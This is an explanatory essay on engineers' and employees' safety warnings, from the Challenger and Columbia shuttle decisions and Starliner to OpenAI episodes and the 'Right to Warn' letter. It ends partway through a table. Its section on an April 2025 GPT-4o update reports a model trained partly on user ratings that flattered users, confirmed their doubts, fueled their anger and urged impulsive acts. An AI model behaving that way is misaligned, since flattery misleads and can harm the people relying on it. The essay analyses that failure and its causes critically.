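Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, kept burning gas from escaping through each joint. At ignition the pressure pushed the metal parts slightly apart, and the primary ring had to close the gap in a fraction of a second.

Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the booster seals at Thiokol, explained the danger in testimony quoted at length in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The primary O-ring had a good chance of sealing in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but a much lower chance after that. If it sealed late, hot gas could erode it, and by then the gap might be too wide for the secondary ring to work. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it, so the ring moves more slowly. Boisjoly compared sealing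 the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

Boisjoly's evidence came from a flight in January 1985. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings on that flight had been at 53°F, the coldest yet. When Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards, he found jet-black grease between the two rings, which meant that hot gas had got past the primary one.

*Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (Boisjoly, 1985), dated 31 July 1985, warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering of a possible disaster. Boisjoly wanted a team that would give the joint top priority, and wrote that otherwise "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight." According to his account at the Online Ethics Center, an attempt to form such a team twelve days earlier had virtually failed. The memo led to the team's first official meeting on 15 August. But his boss stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people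 saw it until Boisjoly read it to the commission after the accident.

NASA itself had classed the joint since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, put a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring erosion. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The two most senior officials responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

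### The teleconference

The forecast for launch time on the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The afternoon before, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, called the engineers together and phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald told him to involve Lund so that engineers, not program managers, would make the decision.

In a short first call at 5:45 p.m., Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, Judson Lovingood, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that some questions needed looking into. Reinartz later told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter up to Aldrich's level.

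The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers went through about 14 charts, some of them handwritten, and Lund gave their conclusion that NASA shouldn't launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

Mulloy replied that the charts didn't change the existing case for flying, because the secondary ring would be in place to seal if the primary one was slow. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said that with a 53-degree limit, NASA might not be able to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by standing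 by its recommendation.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the company's private discussion lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up the table and sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves. They argued that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

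At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had done all he could and believed managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Thiokol's line had been on mute while the engineers argued, so NASA's managers hadn't heard them. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch.

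McDonald kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. When his argument about the O-rings didn't persuade them, he raised the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the ships that recovered the boosters. They told him it wasn't his concern. Mulloy then phoned Aldrich about the ships but didn't mention the O-rings. The launch rules limited the weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joint, so Aldrich heard that NASA might lose some parachutes. McDonald's own position had seemed less clear earlier, though. Just before the private discussion, by Mulloy's and Hardy's accounts, he had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the secondary ring, and Hardy took this as support for launching.

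### What the charts left out

Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F. This weakened the argument in the engineers' charts, because if both a cold flight and a warm one had shown damage, temperature might not matter. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

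The charts gave the history of damage and left out the flights that had come back clean. To see whether cold makes damage more likely, one needs both. The Rogers Commission made the comparison afterwards. Of 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, four had shown O-ring damage, while every colder launch had. With 24 flights in all, that makes three cold flights, all damaged. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that all three cold ones would be among them is

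7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 ≈ 0.017,

or a little under 2%. This is fairly good evidence, though the commission chose the 61-degree dividing line after the fact. It also couldn't tell anyone how much worse a launch below freezing would be, since NASA had never tried one.

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, made this criticism famous in the 1990s. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers didn't have the data Tufte assumed. The relevant temperature is the ring's rather than the air's, and Thiokol hadn't worked it out for every flight. Boisjoly had also told the commission that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back. The engineers based their argument on mechanical evidence, such as hard rubber and black grease, rather than on statistics.

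The reply is mostly fair, because nobody could have drawn Tufte's graph in an afternoon. But even a rough list, by season, of the flights without O-ring damage would have helped to answer the objection about the October flight, which undermined the engineers' case.

McDonald thought 53 degrees was the wrong limit to argue for. He understood why NASA disputed it, since it was only the coldest temperature the engineers happened to have seen, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy said that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald called this asinine, arguing that so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours even at 100 below zero, so a limit on its temperature would not protect any other part of the motor.

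### Proving that it would fail

The engineers' main difficulty was that they had to prove the launch unsafe. Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening the company was trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and it couldn't do so. He said he noticed this reversal only several days later.

Because the data were inconclusive, the burden of proof decided the outcome. Uncertainty delays a launch if the contractor must show that the launch is safe, but allows it if the contractor must show that the launch is dangerous. Nobody could have met the second standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on *Challenger*, so a proof that they would all fail would have been false.

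The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer." Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. It is hard to believe they made none, since the managers had no new test results and changed their minds within half an hour of the remarks.

### Foam on the wing

About 80 seconds into *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's film analysts spotted the strike the next day. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers quickly and accurately estimated the foam's size and its speed, around 500 miles per hour, but couldn't tell exactly where it had hit. Tiles protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry, and reinforced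 carbon panels protected the leading edge.

A Boeing engineer estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that earlier engineers had checked against projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile itself, but the team discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. Those reasons were decent for a small projectile, but nobody knew whether they held for one 400 times larger. The team therefore wanted pictures of the wing, which the military could try to take from the ground or from a satellite.

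Three requests began moving up the hierarchy. The head of the film analysts made the first to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, another NASA manager, with the second. That afternoon, the team assessing the damage chose its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to make the third. He e-mailed his superiors at Johnson Space Center in Houston: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

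Rocha e-mailed his request up through the engineering department rather than through the official route, the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. Engineers felt more comfortable with their own bosses because the team's members had taken so little part in their work. As a result, shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

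Hale and Austin had meanwhile phoned contacts at the Defense Department about getting images, without asking Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. On the morning of 22 January, Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the images. She asked several managers, none of whom had one, but she didn't ask the engineers who were analyzing the strike. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham worried about the time it would take to turn the shuttle for the pictures. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, though none of them had the security clearance to know.

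Rocha then wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and quoting NASA's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it. He told the board that he hadn't wanted to bypass the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the images through that office. The board says Rocha declined, while NASA slides describe a second attempt at his request. Either way, the question reached a flight director, who asked around and declared the matter closed.

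The Columbia engineers had heard that they could have pictures only for a "mandatory need", but when the investigation board asked them what that meant, most shrugged. They needed the pictures to show that the damage was bad enough to justify requesting them. The board found that the engineers were in "the unusual position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe," as Thiokol's engineers had been.

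On 24 January the team presented its results to a room so full that people lined the hallway. The engineers stressed their uncertainty but concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. An hour later the manager they had briefed summarized this for Ham's meeting without their charts. Ham asked whether it meant only replacing some tiles after landing, and the manager said yes. The meeting's official minutes did not mention the foam.

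Ham turned off the request on 22 January, before the engineers had any conclusion to give her. In her defense, the conclusion they later reached was wrong. Rocha himself e-mailed on 26 January that the last case they had studied posed no danger, and a manager who read that message had little reason to overrule him.

She had also said that NASA couldn't do much about any damage. After the accident, the board had NASA examine whether this was true. Workers were already preparing the shuttle *Atlantis* for its next flight, and using it for a rescue would have been very difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. A repair in orbit would have been much riskier.

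### Vaughan's explanation and its rivals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the accident's tenth anniversary, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to a process she called the normalization of deviance, rather than to individual managers or the schedule. A part behaves in a way its design doesn't allow. Engineers investigate and find a reason to think it tolerable, the next flight comes home safely, and the tolerated behavior becomes the standard for judging what happens on later flights. Each step looks reasonable, and nobody has to break a rule. The consultancy Aerossurance discusses her findings in its article *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

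Before both accidents, the shuttle program accepted the risk of a known problem and kept flying. The Rogers Commission says that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the fault in the booster joint, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk." Aldrich learned afterwards that the booster project had stopped reporting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never reached him through the anomaly-tracking system. The shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris. Three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, foam from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck *Columbia* dented a box on another shuttle's booster, but a review accepted the risk and flights continued. During *Columbia*'s flight, Ham reread the review's reasoning and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is."

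That e-mail doesn't fit Vaughan's account well, because Ham had evidently not come to think of the reasoning as normal. Schedule pressure explains it better. Ham was due to help manage the next launch, and if the reasoning failed, NASA would have to delay that flight and perhaps a major piece of the International Space Station.

There is also some evidence of misconduct. Mulloy testified that everyone had been told about the O-rings at the readiness reviews, but the commission found that they were not mentioned at the review for that flight. It also criticized Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems to itself. However, Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's objection, and he then asked for its new recommendation in writing. Managers who knew they were risking the crew's lives would be unlikely to let the contractor stop the launch.

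Vaughan's account is strongest on the years before each accident, when managers and many engineers sincerely came to accept damage that should have alarmed them. It explains less about Thiokol's half-hour private discussion during the Challenger teleconference, when managers overrode their engineers' advice against launching and gave way to NASA, their customer. The accounts also suggest different remedies. Blaming a few bad managers implies that NASA could fix the problem by replacing them, which the Columbia board warned wouldn't be enough.

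### Boisjoly and his colleagues afterwards

AmericaSpace's *A Catastrophe of the Highest Order* (2012) reports that Boisjoly had worked on the life-support system of the Apollo lunar module before he moved to Utah in 1980. He said that after he gave the commission his memo and testimony, managers cut him off from redesigning the joint, and some colleagues and neighbors shunned him. He went on sick leave within months and never returned to the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

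Thiokol also moved McDonald out of his job after he testified. After members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts, it put him in charge of the redesign. Ebeling had raised the first alarm that afternoon but didn't confront the managers that night. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said on television ten years later that he should have done more.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

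After *Challenger*, the commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office without that authority, and each center's safety staff still reported to the center's director. In 2003, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that had struck *Columbia* but challenged nothing. When asked about getting pictures of the possible damage, NASA's highest-ranking safety official deferred to the shuttle managers.

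The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such an authority, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the solid rocket booster project, could not have waived his own launch constraint six times.

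NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, whose funding and chain of command are outside the programs they check. It also has a formal dissent process, in which anyone involved in a decision can agree, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go up to NASA's administrator. If Boisjoly had been able to use this process, Aldrich would probably have heard about the O-rings. However, someone still has to start the process, and Rocha did not send the e-mail he had written.

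NASA had an early test of the new arrangement in 2006. According to BTW Media, the first shuttle flight after *Columbia* had shed another large piece of foam, and NASA had paused for a further redesign. Before the next flight, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both recommended against launching because of foam elsewhere on the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men accepted his decision, and the flight went well. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, but he had heard the full objection from the people who held it before he made the decision.

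### Starliner

Five thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the space station on its first crewed flight in June 2024. For part of the summer, NASA and Boeing argued over whether its two astronauts could safely return in it. NASA sent the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts returned the following March on a SpaceX spacecraft.

According to The Space Review, NASA officials initially said there was "nothing to dissent" at one stage because nobody had yet proposed a decision. They called the eventual decision unanimous and the meetings tense but not heated.

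The investigators NASA appointed in 2025 heard a different account from the 66 people they interviewed. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes interviewees who remembered yelling, and one who called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in." Some felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe instead of Boeing showing it was safe, a reversal of the burden of proof that the board had condemned two decades earlier. Investigators found that optimistic presentations by strong personalities discouraged dissent. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) also describes people berating safety engineers and ignoring dissenting views.

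The pressures were also familiar. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the program had been within six months of a planned launch date. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that the administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue." NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. It also classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, though SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that Isaacman didn't mean to equate it with the shuttle disasters. NASA's outside safety panel thought an early mishap declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide.

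Still, the doubters prevailed, and their worry proved justified when another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, leaving only one working thruster for that axis of control. Losing that one too would have killed a crew. It is uncertain how much credit the dissent process deserves, because in 2024 NASA could bring the astronauts home on a second company's spacecraft that was already flying, an option it lacked in 1986 and 2003.

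## Warnings raised inside OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Investigators questioned the people behind the two shuttle decisions and published their memos and e-mails. Nobody has yet published anything comparable about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Outsiders know about its staff's warnings from a former employee's interview, company statements, news reports, and lawsuits whose claims no court has tested. In three cases, these sources are enough to trace a warning most of the way to a decision.

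### The security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. That year he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

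He described what happened next in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security. Within days he learned that those leaders were very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

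Aschenbrenner bypassed the regular chain of command by writing to the board, though only mildly, since the memo stayed inside the company. Patel offered the bypass as a defense of the warning Aschenbrenner received. But the board is supposed to supervise the executives, and it can't do that well if it hears only from them.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, a lawyer first asked him about his views on AI progress and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then told employees that he had leaked information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) by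 2027 or 2028. He didn't see how that could be secret, because OpenAI had publicly given his team a four-year planning horizon. He also said the company told him it would only have warned him about the leak if it hadn't already warned him about the memo.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation," according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story. The story also revealed that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from employees' discussions of its technology, but didn't reach the systems where it builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information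 and they believed he was a private individual.

The Times treats this hack as the incident behind the memo, but the dates conflict. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the hack before Aschenbrenner joined, while Aschenbrenner said the incident he described came a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee. Either Aschenbrenner meant a different incident or someone has the order wrong.

The two accounts of the dismissal could both be true only if OpenAI regards the leak as the reason for it, and the earlier warning he received as being about his behavior rather than what he had said about security. Even then, going to the board would have made his punishment worse. An outsider can't tell which account is right without the memo, the warning and the company's record of the dismissal.

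Aschenbrenner admits that he wasn't always diplomatic. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile of him, quotes an OpenAI researcher who found his readiness to annoy senior people alarming. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked there at the same time, admired how Aschenbrenner took up a neglected proposal for marking AI-generated text and pushed for it. As with Sims, Aschenbrenner's manner had little to do with whether he was right. OpenAI could have tested his claim directly by hiring an outside team to try to steal the weights.

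The dismissal became public in April 2024 as a story about leaks. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later. He was free to do so partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, giving up equity worth close to a million dollars.

### The update that flattered its users

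About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model most of them used, and it turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, the company explained how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The office responsible wrote the review, but much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

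In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

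Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, as well as safety tests that focused mostly on malicious use. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these testers' impressions, and it chose to release it.

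By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). Measurements often should overrule hunches, but the A/B test was a poor measure here because it showed whether users liked the model. Flattery is a good way to be liked, so the fault probably raised the score. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on users' ratings, so the test and the model shared a bias. Newport's depth recorder had the same weakness, because it misread the depth in the same way as the torpedo did.

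Some invented figures show what the testers' unease was worth. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault in their behavior, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. They will then be uneasy about 8 faulty updates and 27 sound ones, so the chance that an update which worries them is faulty is

8 / (8 + 27) ≈ 0.23.

A good A/B result should lower this number only if faulty updates tend to do worse in A/B tests than sound ones. A flattering update probably does better, so the result shouldn't have reassured anyone on that point. On the same figures, though, about three in four of the delays that testers asked for would be unnecessary. A company might reasonably accept unnecessary delays to avoid giving bad advice to a large share of 500 million people, but managers who had seen favorable test results understandably didn't.

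Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers had to show that something was wrong without being able to say exactly what.

OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let users volunteer for early trials of some updates, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

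The commitment to qualitative evidence is the most important of these because it would have covered the April warning. But OpenAI didn't say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch, or who would decide. Outsiders would have noticed the flattery on their own, but they know about the testers' doubts because the company chose to disclose them.

### The account OpenAI didn't report

In February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring it to the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to refer it.

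The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Other outlets' summaries differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees eventually decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. If that is right, leaders may have overruled employees who wanted to call the police.

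The company's threshold for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning". She also said the company had to protect the privacy of the vast majority of people, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

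Privacy is a serious reason for a strict reporting threshold. If a looser rule led OpenAI to report just one in 100,000 of its 500 million weekly users, the police would hear about 5,000 people, many of whom might be writing fiction or venting. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. However, the threshold combined how likely an attack was with how soon it would come, even though someone can be dangerous without having mentioned a date.

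On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Bond (2026) describes for NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but may not yet be able to prove it.

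Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks NPR quotes, he doesn't address whether the investigators recommended calling the police, the most important question for judging how the company treated its staff's warning.

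More of the evidence may come out. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has since failed to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

In her letter, O'Leary said that mental health and behavioral experts now helped assess difficult cases. OpenAI had also made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account to the police. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. The policy's wording has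 also become firmer. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police. In *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, it said "we notify law enforcement".

O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago". Reporters asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI already had a banned account on file that it would have reported to the police under the new rule. O'Leary mentioned no review of old cases. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later.

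### What decision-makers would count

The flagged account was the most solid evidence in these episodes because every reviewer could read the same messages, but it had no more effect than the testers' vague impression. In both cases OpenAI had already set its criteria. A referral required a sufficiently imminent plan, and a launch required mainly good scores. More violent messages or more uneasy testers might not have changed either decision. Aschenbrenner's memo did reach people who took it seriously, but by his account the company's leaders treated sending it as misconduct.

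OpenAI responded to the two later failures by changing its own rules, which was probably right, since staff had already noticed what mattered. The new rules will also produce more false alarms, delaying launches and sending police to harmless people. The company still applies the rules itself, and Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them.

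These episodes are a poor guide to how often OpenAI acts on warnings from its staff. The public heard about them because news of a firing leaked, an update failed in front of millions of people, and a user committed murder. If testers' doubts had stopped an earlier update, or a call to the police had prevented a shooting, outsiders might never have learned of it. Collections of cases have the same bias. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has published 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, and 16 of them are known only because insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. People have little reason to go to journalists when their managers have fixed the problem, so warnings that leaders heeded are almost certainly undercounted. It would help to know how many accounts OpenAI referred to the police in 2025, and how many launches it has delayed because a tester objected.

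## AI company employees who went public, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024, few people outside OpenAI knew what was in the exit agreement that Leopold Aschenbrenner had refused to sign, because those who signed it also promised not to mention that it existed. Another departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, made it public, partly by accident.

### A refusal and a secret contract

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he thought the company was neglecting safety to develop its models faster. He said so on the forum LessWrong but didn't mention the exit agreement.

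Then a LessWrong user, simeon_c, posted a request for funders of AI safety work to repay some of what Kokotajlo had presumably lost by not signing. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would leave the family a little over $300,000 in other assets. He said he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, but added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". He still couldn't publish the company's secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining remained in force.

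On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreement in Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that it barred people from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. People who refused to sign could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Gizmodo reports that some had only a week to decide. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

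More than 500 people may have signed, and AIWI says that such terms apparently went back to 2017. The terms probably stayed secret that long because people didn't decide independently. Each saw a standard form with a large sum of money attached and had never heard of anyone refusing it. If 500 people had decided independently, each with a 99% chance of signing and keeping quiet, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

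OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. On 23 May OpenAI repeated this to former employees and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork. It also released former staff from their existing non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized. Kokotajlo kept his shares, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

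Altman also said he hadn't known about the provision for canceling equity. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some with his signature, including one from April 2023. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures show only that he could have known. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

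The contract and the signatures were new evidence that anyone could read. They showed that OpenAI had been discouraging criticism, but they had no bearing on whether its models were dangerous. Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in the company was an opinion that may well have been informed, but outsiders could not test it.

Altman said that staff had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month. If so, the publicity only sped up a change already under way, though a company that wanted to fix the problem quietly could have told its former employees earlier. One LessWrong user thought the forum thread might have prompted Piper's reporting, but AIWI notes that she hasn't confirmed this. It was also hard for outsiders to tell who had been released from the terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, counted only seven people who had publicly said that the terms didn't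 bind them.

### Thirteen signatures and four requests

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Five were current employees, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

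The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have weak obligations to share it. Employees could share it instead, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much because they cover illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

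They accepted that a company has real secrets. They said that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and an independent expert body, employees should use that process first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public.

The letter contained no new evidence that any particular model was unsafe. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the group mainly for disclosing so little. It found only one specific allegation, about the testing of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which Microsoft denied at the time. The criticism is fair when applied to the case for alarm, but less fair when applied to the letter, which asked for permission to disclose. People bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily prove in public that the agreements are hiding something important.

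OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, and pointed to an anonymous hotline that it had opened in April. The signatories' requests fared as follows, mostly by AIWI's account:

| Request | What companies did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts against criticism over risks, and no threats to earned equity | OpenAI dropped its clause, except in mutual agreements; Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements | OpenAI acted in May 2024; Anthropic said it began on 1 June |
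| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI has a hotline, but AIWI finds it unclear how far its process is separate from lawyers, HR and executives | The hotline opened in April 2024 |
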